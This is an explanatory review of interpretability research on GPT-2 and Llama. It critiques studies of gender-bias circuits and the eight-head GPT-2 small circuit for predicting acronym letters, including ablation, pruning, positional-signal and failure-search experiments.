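They used edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every edge at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. In GPT-2 small, the important edges were concentrated in layers 2 to 6, well before the late heads that Chintam and colleagues found. The two results don't conflict, since this search also covered feed-forward layers and earlier positions. The highest-scoring edge for both templates runs from the token embedding to MLP0, and the next runs from the embedding to head 0.5. Nearly all of the model's information about a word passes through MLP0, and "doctor" differs from "broadcaster" in much more than gender, so these edges may simply be how the model processes the occupation.

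Chandna and colleagues call the bias highly localized, but their evidence for this is thin. Ablating the top 40 percent of edges in GPT-2 small removed more than 90 percent of the measured bias, and GPT-2 large needed 60 percent for a similar reduction. If the figure for GPT-2 small means 40 percent of all 32,491 edges, about 13,000 edges were removed, and removing that many influential edges would probably disrupt most of what the model does.

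The comparison of sentences is more useful. The "mistake" and "miracle" templates gave substantially overlapping sets of edges in all three models, so the gender result does not depend entirely on one wording. For nationality bias, however, changing "Afghan people are so" to "As expected, Afghan people are so" left very little overlap. The gender and nationality edges had almost no overlap with each other.

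*Dissecting Bias in LLMs* also reports that fine-tuning changes which edges matter, even when the fine-tuning text is Shakespeare, which is unrelated to the prompts. It shows this comparison only for nationality prompts, so it leaves untested whether the gender circuit is stable under fine-tuning. Later summaries tend to omit this restriction. For example, *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (2026), a study of "us versus them" bias, describes both demographic and gender bias as shifting under fine-tuning.

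Finally, Chandna and colleagues tried to reduce bias without training, by replacing the values on the top edges with their corrupted values while the model ran. They also tested the model's ability to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English and to recognise named entities. Each cell gives the reduction in bias for the "mistake" template, then for the "miracle" template.

| Model | Edges patched | Gender bias | Acceptability | Named entities |
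|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 400 | 21.9% / 19.9% | 0.7% / 2.6% | 2.7% / 2.8% |
| GPT-2 large | 1,000 | 2.9% / 1.2% | 6.4% / 10.0% | 0.2% / 1.2% |
| Llama-2 | 3,000 | 28.8% / 25.0% | 5.7% / 7.1% | 6.3% / 3.9% |

GPT-2 small lost a fifth of its measured bias with little loss in performance. In GPT-2 large, performance on acceptability judgements fell more than the bias did. Neither of the other tests measures whether the model still uses "she" for a woman, which is the ability most likely to get worse.

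### Whether the same components produce correct pronouns

Veloso and Schütze tested this ability directly, in two newer models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B. Their prompts vary the subject of the same sentence: "The woman is nice, isn't", "Mary is nice, isn't", "The sister is nice, isn't" and "The nurse is nice, isn't". The names come from Mathwin and Corlouer's list, and the stereotypical subjects include traits ("the nurturing person") as well as occupations. For each kind of subject they looked for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance, then ran each circuit on the prompts for the others. In Llama, the share of performance recovered was:

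| Factual subject | Stereotype circuit on factual prompts | Factual circuit on stereotype prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Gendered word ("woman") | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Name ("Mary") | 0.97 | 0.71 |
| Gendered noun ("sister") | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The circuit for occupational stereotypes is nearly enough to get pronouns right for "woman", "sister" and "Mary". The circuits for factual gender do less well on stereotypes, so the model seems to use extra components for words like "nurse". The difference could also come from circuit size, since the circuits need not be the same size and a larger one would do better on other tasks. The pattern is weaker in Olmo, where the stereotype circuit scores 0.98 to 1.00 on factual gender and the factual gender circuits score 0.84 to 0.91 on stereotypes.

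Edge overlap also suggests partial separation between the stereotype circuit for pronouns and the factual circuits. In Llama, the edges that the stereotype circuit shares with a factual circuit make up 40 to 46 percent of all the edges in either circuit. For two factual circuits, the overlap is 57 to 67 percent.

Veloso and Schütze then zeroed the feed-forward neurons that mattered most for prompts asking the gender of a stereotypical subject. Zeroing 50 neurons in Llama lowered the probability of the stereotypical answer from 68 to 47 percent. It also made the model worse on factual prompts, which a test containing only stereotypes would not have shown. The probability of the correct answer on those prompts fell from 91 to 80 percent, and the share of correct answers fell from 100 to 90 percent. Zeroing random neurons had no significant effect.

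The stereotypical answer lost more probability than the factual one, but this doesn't necessarily show that the neurons matter more for stereotypes, because a prediction that starts at 91 percent can lose much of its lead before its probability drops far. Veloso and Schütze ran a better test of separation by removing only the neurons that appear in the stereotype set and in none of the factual ones. The effect was too small to change the models' final answers. So some neurons are specific to stereotypes, but the influential ones are shared. For example, one neuron in Olmo's last layer, whose output weights separate "she", "her" and "herself" from words like "spokesman", matters for pronouns after "woman", "Mary", "sister" and "nurse".

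Some of these neurons may not be specific to gender. When just five were removed from Olmo, the number of personal pronouns among its ten most likely continuations for each stereotype prompt fell from 308 to 130 in total, and verbs replaced many of them. The model had become less likely to produce any pronoun at all. Nanda raised the same concern about the name circuit.

The evidence for GPT-2 small is less direct. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve tasks in the model and found that occupation prompts and name prompts rely on similar components. But the same cluster contains a task about famous people's professions ("Hegel aspired to become a"), so gender can't be the only reason for the similarity. Two components that the paper classed as specific to subject–verb agreement also supported the pronoun in both gender tasks, which suggests that some of the shared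 processing is grammatical.

The fine-tuning results suggest the opposite. BLiMP includes a test of whether words like "himself" and "herself" match the gender of the person they refer to, and GPT-2 small scored 0.95 on it both before and after Chintam and colleagues retrained the DiffMask+ heads. But retraining adjusts a head without removing it, so the model could still have been using those heads to choose correct pronouns. The unchanged score shows only that a modest reduction in bias need not harm agreement.

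A direct test would be to ablate the ten heads in GPT-2 small and count how often the model still continues "The woman said that" with "she". Neither Chintam and colleagues nor Chandna and colleagues report this test. Ablation seems likely to do some damage, because the search favoured heads whose output after "man" or "woman" was enough to change the pronoun.

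## Three-letter acronyms: the task and the eight heads

To continue "The Chief Executive Officer (", GPT-2 small has to produce "C", then "E", then "O". The prompt contains these letters, so the model can copy them, which it couldn't do with "he" or "she" in the pronoun task. It has to copy three times, each time from the next word. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, traced this behaviour to eight of the model's 144 attention heads. They chose acronyms because earlier circuit studies had covered only single-token answers, and they believe theirs was the first mechanistic study of a behaviour that takes several tokens.

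They split the task into three single-token predictions. Each prompt includes the correct earlier letters, so a mistake on the first letter can't affect the second, as it could if GPT-2 wrote the whole acronym itself. For example, to test the third letter of "Cane Knee Lender", they used the prompt "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", with "L" as the answer.

### How tokenization shapes the prompts

GPT-2's byte-pair encoding complicates the acronym task because it gives frequent strings their own tokens, including common words such as " Name" and letter sequences such as "ABC". When a word is a single token, its first letter has no separate position in the prompt, so the model must have learned the token's spelling to predict that letter. If the acronym itself is a single token, there are no separate letters to predict.

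García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore set two rules:

- Each word must split into exactly two tokens, a capital letter with the space before it and the remainder of the word, as in "| C|ane|".
- The acronym must split into exactly three tokens, one for each letter, as in "|C|K|L|".

The example prompt then consists of these tokens:

`|The| C|ane| K|nee| L|ender| (|C|K|`

All the prompts have this layout, so a given position always holds the same kind of token. A researcher can therefore patch the position of the third word's capital letter without touching the rest of the word. The model can't simply repeat that letter's token to complete the acronym, because the " L" in " Lender" includes a space and is a different vocabulary entry from the acronym's "L".

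Few words and acronyms satisfy the rules. The researchers started with a public list of 6,775 common English nouns, of which 381 split as required. Of the 26³ = 17,576 possible three-letter acronyms, 2,740 split into three single letters. The researchers dropped those containing X, Q or U, because few common nouns begin with those letters, leaving 1,154 acronyms.

The next step of their description mentions "152 possible acronyms" without explaining the number. It could be a slip, or they could have applied another filter, for example because the 381 nouns don't cover all the remaining letters. The number of acronyms affects how varied the 800 prompts in the final dataset are. With 152 acronyms, each would occur about five times on average, while with 1,154, many would not occur and most of the others would occur only once or twice.

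To make each prompt, they picked a random acronym, then a random noun for each letter. They could have made far more than 800 prompts but were limited by computing power. They note that the study of how GPT-2 small compares years used 490.

The rules make the mechanism easier to see but narrow what the circuit explains. "Chief", "Executive" and "Officer" are common words, so GPT-2 probably has a single token for each, which would mean the usual example of the task breaks the first rule.

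### Why the acronyms are nonsense

"Central Processing Unit (CPU)" must have appeared many times in GPT-2's training data, so the model could complete this acronym from memory without using the first letters of the words. Patching on such prompts might identify the components that recall acronyms instead of those that build them. A random combination such as "Wreck Vibe Zipper (WVZ)" avoids this problem because it is very unlikely to occur in the training text. The second tokenization rule also helps, because frequent letter sequences tend to have their own token, so the acronyms that split into three letters are mostly unfamiliar.

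García-Carrasco and colleagues also tried made-up words, each consisting of a space and a capital letter followed by one to three random lower-case tokens. They report the same results as with real nouns but give no figures. If the results are the same, the mechanism doesn't depend on the meaning of the words or on each word having exactly two tokens.

These results don't show how GPT-2 completes a familiar acronym such as "CPU". It might use a memorized answer, build the acronym with the same eight heads, or do both. The study doesn't compare familiar acronyms with random ones, which would help settle this.

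### How the study measures success

In indirect object identification, the wrong answer is always the other name in the sentence. Here, any other capital letter could be the wrong answer, so García-Carrasco and colleagues use whichever scores highest. For letter i of the acronym, with correct answer a_i, the logit difference is

d_i = logit(a_i) − max logit(l),

where the maximum is over all capital letters l other than a_i. The result is positive exactly when the correct letter scores higher than every other capital.

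A score of 0 means something different here than in the two-name task, where a model with no information about which name is correct would average about 0. In the acronym task, a model that predicts a capital letter but has no information about which one will usually score below 0, because one of the 25 wrong letters will usually rank highest.

The full model's average over all three letters and all 800 prompts is 2.22, which the researchers translate into an average "∼ 90.2% probability difference". The name is misleading. With the formula for two competing answers,

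1 / (1 + e^−2.22) = 0.902,

so 90.2 percent is the probability of the correct letter if only that letter and the runner-up compete. The difference between their two probabilities would be about 80 percentage points. The figure isn't an accuracy either, and the correct letter's actual probability must be lower, because the other 24 capitals and the rest of the vocabulary also receive some.

### Three ways to corrupt a prompt

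To find the circuit, the researchers used noising, copying activations from corrupted runs into clean ones. They used three kinds of corrupted prompt, each of which changes a different piece of information. For the third letter of the example they are:

| What changes | Corrupted prompt | Letter the words call for |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean prompt) | The Cane Knee Lender (CK | L |
| Current word | The Cane Knee **Tandem** (CK | T |
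| Previous words | The **Ego Icy** Lender (CK | L |
| Previously predicted letters | The Cane Knee Lender (**BJ** | L |

They did the same for the first and second letters, except that the first letter has no previous words or letters to corrupt.

Changing the current word from "Lender" to "Tandem" changes the answer, so patching with this prompt shows where the model carries the letter it is about to write. García-Carrasco and colleagues first replaced the whole residual stream at one position before one layer. In the early layers, replacing it at " L", the capital letter of the current word, lowered the logit difference by up to 5. From layer 8 onwards, the effect shifted to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. Some components in the later layers must therefore move the letter from the word to the end of the prompt.

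Patching heads one at a time identified four that mattered for predicting all three letters: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. Patching harmed predictions of the third letter more than the first. The researchers think this is because the model has two letters of context by then and is more confident, so its confidence can drop by more.

On average, one of these four heads, 8.11, attends from the last position mostly to the capital letter that comes next in the acronym (" L" in the example). The other three attend more to the correct capital than to the other two, but less cleanly, and 9.9 and 10.10 also attend strongly to the rest of the previous word ("nee"). The researchers call all four **letter mover heads**, a name that recalls the name mover heads of the indirect object circuit.

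They also patched the feed-forward layers and report, again without figures, that these were not relevant. They had expected this because the task mostly involves moving information between positions.

Changing the previous words from "Cane Knee" to "Ego Icy" leaves the answer as "L". If patching still hurts performance, the model must be using those words, most likely to track its position in the phrase.

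Patching did harm, but much less than before. The effect on the residual stream suggests that information moves from the previous word's capital letter to the current word's capital in layers 1 and 2, and from there to the last position starting at about layer 5. At the current word's capital, the effect is spread across many heads, of which the researchers single out 4.11, 1.0 and 2.2. Judging by the scale of the published plots, each changes the logit difference by about 0.1 at most, while the letter movers' effects are on a scale of 2. Head 4.11 is in layer 4, so it can't be responsible for the movement in layers 1 and 2.

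The researchers describe these three as previous token heads "or fuzzy versions of it". Some fuzziness is necessary, because the token before " L" is "nee", while " K" is two tokens back. One head could move information about " K" to "nee" and a later head could move it to " L", or a single head could spread its attention over several earlier tokens. The patching experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. They also don't show whether the heads pass on the letter itself, because the corruption replaces all of "Knee", not just its capital.

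At the last position, heads 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10 had the largest effects. They attend mostly to the rest of the previous word and to the current word's capital letter, where the earlier heads have moved information. So 8.11 and 10.10 copy the next letter and also carry information about the words before it.

Changing the previously predicted letters from "CK" to "BJ", while leaving all the words intact, hurt the model's prediction more than changing the previous words did. The effect appeared at the last letter's position in every layer. The model evidently uses the letter it has just written to find the next one.

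García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that information about the previous letter can reach the letter movers by two routes. It can come directly from the "K" in the acronym, at the position where the letter movers already operate. It can also come from the word "Knee", through the fuzzy previous token heads and then 5.8, 8.11 and 10.10. The direct route is simpler, which would explain why the route through the words has so little effect.

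But the small effect could also result from noising, which tends to miss redundant routes, so these experiments may underestimate what the fuzzy heads can do. Patching them while the acronym's letters are also corrupted would show how much they contribute when the model has to rely on them.

Neither letter in the "BJ" prompt starts a word in the phrase, so the model may do worse either because it can't find its position in the phrase or because the text no longer looks like a phrase followed by its acronym. A prompt ending in "(KC" would test more directly whether the model uses the last letter to find its position. If it does, "C" should make it more likely to predict "K", the first letter of the word after "Cane".

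### The eight heads

The three sets of experiments give the following circuit. "Works at" is the position at which the head writes its output.

| Role | Heads | Works at | Attends mostly to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter movers | 8.11, 9.9, 10.10, 11.4 | The last position | The capital letter of the current word |
| Fuzzy previous token heads | 4.11, 1.0, 2.2 | The capital letter of the current word | The token before, or slightly further back |
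| Carrier of information about earlier words | 5.8, helped by 8.11 and 10.10 | The last position | The remainder of the previous word and the current capital |

The original paper doesn't name the role of head 5.8. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026), which uses this circuit to test automated researchers, lists 5.8 as the only information bridge head. This classification is tidier, but it doesn't show that two of the letter movers do the same work.

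At least four of the eight heads also belong to the indirect object circuit, where 9.9 is a name mover, 5.8 is an induction head, and 2.2 and 4.11 are previous token heads. They seem to behave similarly in both tasks. Induction heads attend to the token after an earlier occurrence of the current one. If 5.8 matches the "K" in the acronym to the " K" in "Knee", it should attend to "nee", which is one of the two places where García-Carrasco and colleagues found it attending. They didn't test this explanation, and a head could attend in the same way in two tasks while moving different information.

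A follow-up study by García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives some evidence that the letter movers don't depend on the strict tokenization rule. They built new prompts from a list of 91,000 nouns and kept only words that are a single token, as in "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ". The "A" in "Amp" is not a separate token, so the model needs information about which letter the word begins with. When they replaced the third word and patched every head, 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9 again had the largest effects. They did not single out 11.4.

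This replication is only partial, because the same researchers ran it on the same model and tested only the third letter. Later work has mostly kept to the third letter too. Haklay and colleagues define the task that way, as does *S^3martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026), which uses it alongside indirect object identification to test a new method of finding circuits. As a result, multi-token completion, the original reason for choosing acronyms, has received little further study.

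### Running the model with only the eight heads

Patching shows that individual heads matter, but it doesn't test whether they are enough together. To test that, García-Carrasco and colleagues mean-ablated the heads outside the circuit, using averages over the whole dataset.

The prompts share a layout but have different letters, so these averages keep what the prompts have in common and lose the particular letters. For example, they could still carry the information that a capital letter comes next. The measure also excludes this information, because it compares capital letters only with each other. The test therefore covers how GPT-2 chooses the right letter, not how it detects that an acronym is due. This design mostly separates those two questions, whereas the "That person" baseline for pronouns mixed up two similar ones.

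The researchers ablated all 144 heads, then restored the eight one by one in the order 8.11, 9.9, 10.10, 11.4, 5.8, 4.11, 2.2, 1.0. With no heads restored, the logit difference was negative, as expected from guessing. Restoring 8.11 alone raised the average logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2. This is equivalent to raising the correct letter's probability from roughly 27 to 88 percent when only it and its strongest rival are compared. The average kept rising as they restored the other heads, and with all eight it matched the full model.

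The researchers describe performance as preserved "and even slightly improved". As with the pronoun circuit that outperformed GPT-2, the improvement is probably because some of the ablated heads normally make the correct answer less likely. If so, a complete description of how GPT-2 handles acronyms would have to include those heads.

The order in which the heads were restored also limits what the test shows about each one. Head 5.8 was restored while 4.11, 2.2 and 1.0, which were supposed to supply it with information about earlier words, were still ablated, so its contribution at that point can't have come from passing on their output. A different order would have changed how much each head appeared to contribute.

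### Whether the feed-forward layers stayed on

The paper doesn't make clear whether this test ablated the feed-forward layers. It first describes ablating "every other component" outside the circuit, which would include all 12 of them. But it then describes the empty circuit as one with every head ablated, and its conclusion states that ablating "every other head" preserved performance. The feed-forward layers most likely ran normally throughout, as they did when Wang and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit. If so, the study isolated eight heads plus all the feed-forward layers.

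A second follow-up supports this reading. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) tried to cut GPT-2 small down to the parts it needs for a single task. Their algorithm resembles automatic circuit discovery and uses the same kind of threshold, but it replaces whole heads with their average output instead of patching single connections. It also deletes the heads that fall below the threshold, so the resulting model is smaller and faster.

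They ran it five times on batches of 250 acronym prompts, again for the third letter only:

| What the algorithm could remove | Reduction in size | Accuracy on the third letter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (full model) | 0% | about 90.6% |
| Heads only | 32.9% | 99.9% |
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 63.7% | 78.6% |

(The figure for the full model follows from the reported changes in accuracy. The reductions leave out the embedding and unembedding matrices.)

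When the algorithm could also remove feed-forward layers, accuracy fell well below that of the full model. One such model, with three heads and six feed-forward layers, was 83.6 percent accurate. So at least some of these layers contribute to the task, and eight heads would be unlikely to match the full model with all 12 feed-forward layers ablated. This is consistent with the earlier patching result that feed-forward layers are not relevant, because patching replaced one layer at a time with its output on a very similar prompt, while pruning removed several layers together.

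### Whether all eight heads are necessary

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested only one of the three criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed, faithfulness. Restoring heads one by one gives a rough idea of what each adds, but it doesn't test minimality. The evidence that the circuit needs the four heads outside the letter mover group is weak, especially for 4.11, 2.2 and 1.0, which have very small patching effects.

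The pruning results cast further doubt on whether the third letter needs all eight heads. With every feed-forward layer in place, two heads were enough for 99.9 percent accuracy. García-Carrasco and colleagues acknowledge that two or three heads recover almost all the performance, and that some heads in their original circuit contribute very little. The other heads may still be useful, because accuracy measures only whether the model ranks the right letter first, and a head could make the model more confident without changing the score. The first letter may also need heads that the third doesn't, since the model has no earlier letter to guide it.

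Completeness is the larger gap, because the researchers themselves say the circuit contains redundancy, and faithfulness scores can't reveal a missing backup. The pruning study hints that such backups exist. Its pruned models kept on average 20 percent of the eight original heads and 0.30 percent of the other 136. Since each model had two heads, these averages and their spread are possible only if both heads came from the original circuit in three of the five runs, and one came from outside it in the other two. Some head that isn't on the list can therefore contribute enough to the task for the algorithm to keep it.

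A completeness test would remove a letter mover, such as head 8.11, from both the circuit and the full model. If the full model's performance dropped much less than the circuit's, the list of eight heads would be too short.

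## How letter mover heads find and copy a first letter, and when they fail

To predict the third letter of the acronym in "The Cane Knee Lender (CK", a letter mover head must use its QK circuit to find " L" among the earlier tokens and its OV circuit to raise the score of "L". García-Carrasco and colleagues identified the copying fairly directly from the model's weights. Their account of how the heads find the right letter is less settled because it depends on how the model tracks word order. In a later study, they searched for prompts on which the model predicts the wrong letter and tried to trace the errors to particular heads.

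### Reading the copying from the weights

A head's full OV circuit shows what the head would write if it gave all its attention to one token. The calculation has three steps:

1. Take the embedding e_t of a token t, such as " L".
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix, which gives the vector that the head would add to the residual stream.
3. Multiply that vector by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every entry in the vocabulary.

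In symbols, the scores are W_U W_OV e_t, where W_U is the unembedding matrix. The calculation doesn't use a prompt at all.

García-Carrasco and colleagues ran it for the 26 capital letters, each with and without a leading space, and recorded the scores of the same 52 tokens. This gives four 26-by-26 grids, with the attended letter along one side and the output letter along the other. If a head copies letters, the highest scores lie on the diagonal, where the two letters match.

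For head 8.11 alone, the researchers found only a faint diagonal, and only when the attended letter had a leading space. The diagonal became clear when they added up the results for all four letter movers. They concluded that the heads turn a capital with a leading space into the same capital without the space. The task requires this because the words contain " L" and the acronym needs "L".

According to the study, the diagonal appears in both grids where the attended letter has a leading space. Those two grids presumably differ in whether the output letter also has a leading space. If so, the heads also raise the score of " L", and some other part of the model has to prevent it from being predicted after an opening bracket. The study's logit difference couldn't detect this, because it compares only capitals without a space.

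The faint result for 8.11 is puzzling, since restoring this head alone had been enough to make the model predict the third letter well. One likely reason is that the calculation starts from the raw embedding. By layer 8, the residual stream at " L" also contains what MLP0 and other early components added, and 8.11 may copy mainly from that. When Wang and colleagues tested the name mover heads, they dealt with this problem by starting from the residual stream after MLP0. The same change might give 8.11 a much clearer diagonal.

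Adding the four heads together also makes the diagonal clearer, even though no single head copies any better. Suppose each head raises the matching letter's score by s and gives the other letters unrelated scores that vary by about σ. Together, the four heads raise the matching letter's score by 4s, while the unrelated scores, if they are independent, vary by only about 2σ, so the diagonal stands out twice as clearly. The sum is still reasonable to examine because the model adds the heads' outputs together. But the clear diagonal could come from four faint ones or from a strong one in 9.9, 10.10 or 11.4, and García-Carrasco and colleagues don't show those three heads separately.

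Patching showed that the letter mover heads matter on 800 particular prompts, but a head can matter just by supplying information to later heads. The full OV circuit, computed from the weights, shows that the letter movers can raise the right letter's score themselves. This analysis doesn't depend on the choice of corrupted prompt, and it covers every letter, including X, Q and U, which the dataset left out.

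It can't show where the heads attend when the model reads real text. García-Carrasco and colleagues therefore also plotted how much head 8.11 attended to a capital letter against how much it added to the matching letter's logit. When the model was predicting the second letter, for instance, the head attended more to the second word's capital, and the more it attended to that capital, the more it raised the correct letter's logit.

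Haklay and colleagues independently tested whether the heads in each published group do the same job. For every pair of heads in the circuit, they swapped the QK weights and, separately, the OV weights, and measured how much the model's predictions changed over 40 prompts. Swapping two heads with the same function should change little. From these changes they calculated a silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are more interchangeable with members of their own group than with other heads. The three groups in the acronym circuit scored 0.16, compared with an average of −0.18 for random groupings, so the classification isn't arbitrary.

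But the best groupings that automated systems proposed for the same eight heads scored higher than this one, at 0.30. This may be because 8.11 and 10.10 also carry information about earlier words, so they don't fit neatly into a single group. Some of the advantage may also be luck, since the automated systems had many attempts and their average scores were close to zero. The score covers all eight heads together, so it doesn't show how interchangeable the four letter movers are.

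### How attention can encode position

The second and third letters are easier to match to the right word because GPT-2 can use the letter it has just written. For the first letter, the prompt ends at the opening bracket, so the model can use only the order of the three words.

The letter movers seem to get little of this information from the positional embedding, the vector that GPT-2 adds to each token to mark its place in the text. García-Carrasco and colleagues swapped the positional embeddings of the first and third capitals, " C" and " L" in the example. If head 8.11 relied on them, the swap should have made it treat " L" as the start of the first word, but its attention barely changed. They got similar results with every other pair of capitals and with the other letter movers.

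They then tested the idea that a model can work out a token's position from attention alone, using a special start-of-text token that comes before the prompt. They credit this idea to Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak, who had studied how a four-layer transformer predicts argument names in Python documentation.

Under GPT-2's causal mask, each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, so a later token has to divide the same total attention of 1 among more tokens. If the start token is at position 0 and s_j is the head's score for position j, the share that the token at position i gives to the start is

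A_i0 = e^(s_0) / (e^(s_0) + e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_i)).

Each additional token adds a positive term to the denominator, so the share tends to fall as i grows. If all scores are equal, the share is 1 / (i + 1). Many heads attend heavily to the start token, but the share still falls. The table shows both cases for the example prompt. In the last column, the start token's term is ten times as large as each of the others.

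| Token | Position | Share given to the start, equal scores | Share given to the start, start favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| " C" | 2 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| " K" | 4 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| " L" | 6 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Later heads can detect this share. The start token can attend only to itself, so its residual stream is the same in every prompt, and a given head always copies the same vector from it, v = W_OV x_0. The head adds A_i0 times v to the token at position i, so only the amount of v varies. A token that has received a lot of v must be near the start, so a later head whose QK circuit responds to v can favour the first capital over the third without using positional embeddings.

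The signal is only approximate, since a word that attracts a lot of attention also reduces the start token's share. But it would explain why swapping the positional embeddings had so little effect, because the swap changes the position labels on two tokens without changing how many tokens come before them.

### Swapping the attention to the start token

García-Carrasco and colleagues tested this in two stages. They first took one head at a time and swapped the first capital's attention to the start token with the third capital's. This lowered the logit difference for some heads and raised it for others. They suspect that the heads for which it rose normally work against the right answer, as the negative name movers do in the indirect object circuit, but they didn't investigate this.

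Next, they selected the heads for which the swap had lowered the logit difference by at least 1 percent, made the swap in all of them together, and looked at where the letter movers attended. Attention changed much more than it had with the positional embeddings, and it changed most for the first letter. When they swapped the positional embeddings as well, head 8.11's highest average attention moved from the first word's letter to the third's. They point out that most of this change came from exchanging two numbers in each selected head.

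The result is good evidence that attention to the start token affects where the letter movers attend, but weaker evidence that the model tracks word order mainly this way.

One reason for doubt is that only swapping the first and third capitals had a considerable effect. Swapping the first and second, or the second and third, changed almost nothing. García-Carrasco and colleagues explain that these pairs are closer together, so swapping them disturbs the signal less. The table allows a rough check of this explanation. With equal scores, the first and third capitals differ by 0.19 and the first and second by 0.13, about 70 percent as much. When the head favours the start token, the figure is 57 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as the preference gets stronger. So if heads attend in roughly this way, swapping the first two capitals should disturb the signal at least half as much as swapping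 the first and third.

Because attention depends exponentially on scores, half the disturbance could still cause much less than half the change. But if the letter movers attended only to the capital with the most v, swapping the first and second should have shifted their attention to the second. Their attention didn't shift, which suggests that the model has other information about the order, and that only a large disturbance of the start signal outweighs it.

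Positional embeddings may be part of that other information. Swapping them alone had little effect, but noising experiments like this one can miss a redundant source. Swapping the start attention alone did have an effect, so the sources aren't equally important, but the move from the first letter to the third that the researchers describe came when they made both swaps.

The paper gives two accounts of where the letter movers get their positional information. In the introduction, it comes mainly from attention instead of from the positional embeddings. In the conclusion, it comes "not only by the positional embeddings, but from the attention patterns". The second account fits the evidence better.

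Another possible source is the word "The", which begins every prompt in the dataset and always comes directly before the first capital. A previous token head could pass this information to " C", marking it as the first word without any counting. Testing prompts that begin differently would show whether the model uses this clue.

Part of the swap's effect could also come from giving the heads attention totals that never occur in normal operation. García-Carrasco and colleagues describe exchanging only the two weights and don't mention adjusting the others. With the values in the table's last column, the total attention from " C" would then fall from 1 to about 0.79, and the total from " L" would rise to about 1.21. Changing the weights on some other token by the same amounts would be a useful control.

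If the start token is the main source, the model should have more trouble with acronyms that appear late in a text. With equal attention scores, adding 100 tokens before the phrase reduces the difference between the first and third capitals' attention to the start token from 0.19 to less than 0.001. Accuracy should fall most on the first letter. The study's prompts can't test this prediction because they all have the same short layout.

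### Position and the eight-head circuit

Some of the heads that create the start-of-text signal are outside the eight-head circuit. García-Carrasco and colleagues write in their later work on pruning that other heads in earlier layers supply some of the positional information the circuit uses.

This affects how to interpret the mean-ablation test in which the eight heads matched the full model's performance. All the prompts have the same layout, so a head adds about the same amount of v to the first capital in every prompt. Averaging separately at each position would therefore preserve the positional signal, and the eight heads could still rely on it even though the heads that normally produce it counted as ablated.

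Replacing heads with zeros does remove the signal. When García-Carrasco and colleagues pruned GPT-2 small this way, they couldn't reduce its size by more than about 20 percent without a large drop in accuracy on acronyms. Each head accounts for about 0.23 percent of the parameters they counted, so if they removed only heads, a 20 percent reduction means deleting about 86 and keeping about 58. When they replaced heads with their average outputs instead, they could delete all but two. Position explains only part of this difference, because zeros also disrupt later components in other ways. But the circuit does need some of the constant outputs that averaging preserves.

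Automated researchers might easily miss this part of the mechanism. Haklay and colleagues gave their AI agent a tool for inspecting attention that leaves out the start-of-text token and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. This is sensible for most purposes, because heavy attention to the start token can hide everything else. But this explanation depends on how much attention the start token receives, and the agent can't see that with the tool. The agent could still have detected some effect of position through patching.

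### Searching for prompts that fail

In their 2024 IJCAI study of vulnerabilities, García-Carrasco and colleagues asked whether knowing a circuit helps explain a model's mistakes. They find the circuit for a task, generate prompts on which the model fails, and measure which heads in the circuit contribute to the failures. They tried this method on predicting the third letter of the acronym in their single-token prompts, such as "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ". The main heads for this task are 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9.

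They generated the failures with an adversarial search, which changes an input until the model gets it wrong. Such searches usually follow a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input does the most damage. Text has no small changes, because a token is either one word or another, so they adapted a method from earlier work on prompt tuning:

1. Start with a normal prompt and turn its tokens into embeddings, which are vectors and can change gradually.
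2. Find the real word whose embedding is closest to the current vector for the third word.
3. Put that word in the prompt and calculate how the vector should change to make the model's answer worse.
4. Move the vector in that direction and repeat from step 2.

To decide what counts as worse, they used the margin loss

L = max(f_y − max f_k + κ, 0),

where f_y is the model's score for the correct letter, the inner maximum runs over all other answers, and κ is the margin by which the wrong answer should win. The loss reaches zero once a wrong answer leads by at least κ. The search could change only the third word, and only to another single-token noun in the dataset. García-Carrasco and colleagues repeated it until they had 1,000 failures.

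The search replaces a whole word, which usually changes the correct letter too. The resulting prompts are better described as ordinary prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong than as "adversarial" ones, since that term normally describes inputs that look almost the same as the original but make the model fail.

A simpler search would probably have been enough. Only one word varies in this experiment, so testing every noun in that position would take one run of a small model per noun, and it would give the actual failure rate for each letter. García-Carrasco and colleagues argue that trying words one by one becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text, but that growth doesn't occur when only one word changes. A gradient search may also favour words that are easy to reach from its starting points.

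### The letters A and S

To find out which letters cause trouble, García-Carrasco and colleagues compared how often each letter was the correct answer among the failures and in the original dataset:

Δp = (p_adv − p_orig) / p_orig.

A value of 0 means that the letter is equally common in the failures and the original prompts. A and S stood out, with values of about 6 and 3. The researchers describe them as 6 and 3 times more likely to appear among the failures, but by their formula, prompts that called for an A were about seven times as common there as in the original set, and those that called for an S about four times as common.

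These figures compare letters with each other, so they don't show how often GPT-2 gets an A wrong. If the failures were a random sample of the model's errors, the error rate for A would be seven times the average. That would be 70 percent if the average were 10 percent, but 7 percent if it were 1 percent. The paper doesn't give an error rate for either letter, so the weakness could be serious or fairly minor.

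### Tracing the errors to head 10.10

García-Carrasco and colleagues then used direct logit attribution to measure how much each head added to or subtracted from the correct letter's lead over its strongest rival. On the failures with A, all three main heads lowered that lead, and 10.10 lowered it considerably more than the other two. The colour scale of the published plot runs from −0.4 to 0.4, which suggests that even 10.10 lowered the lead by less than one logit.

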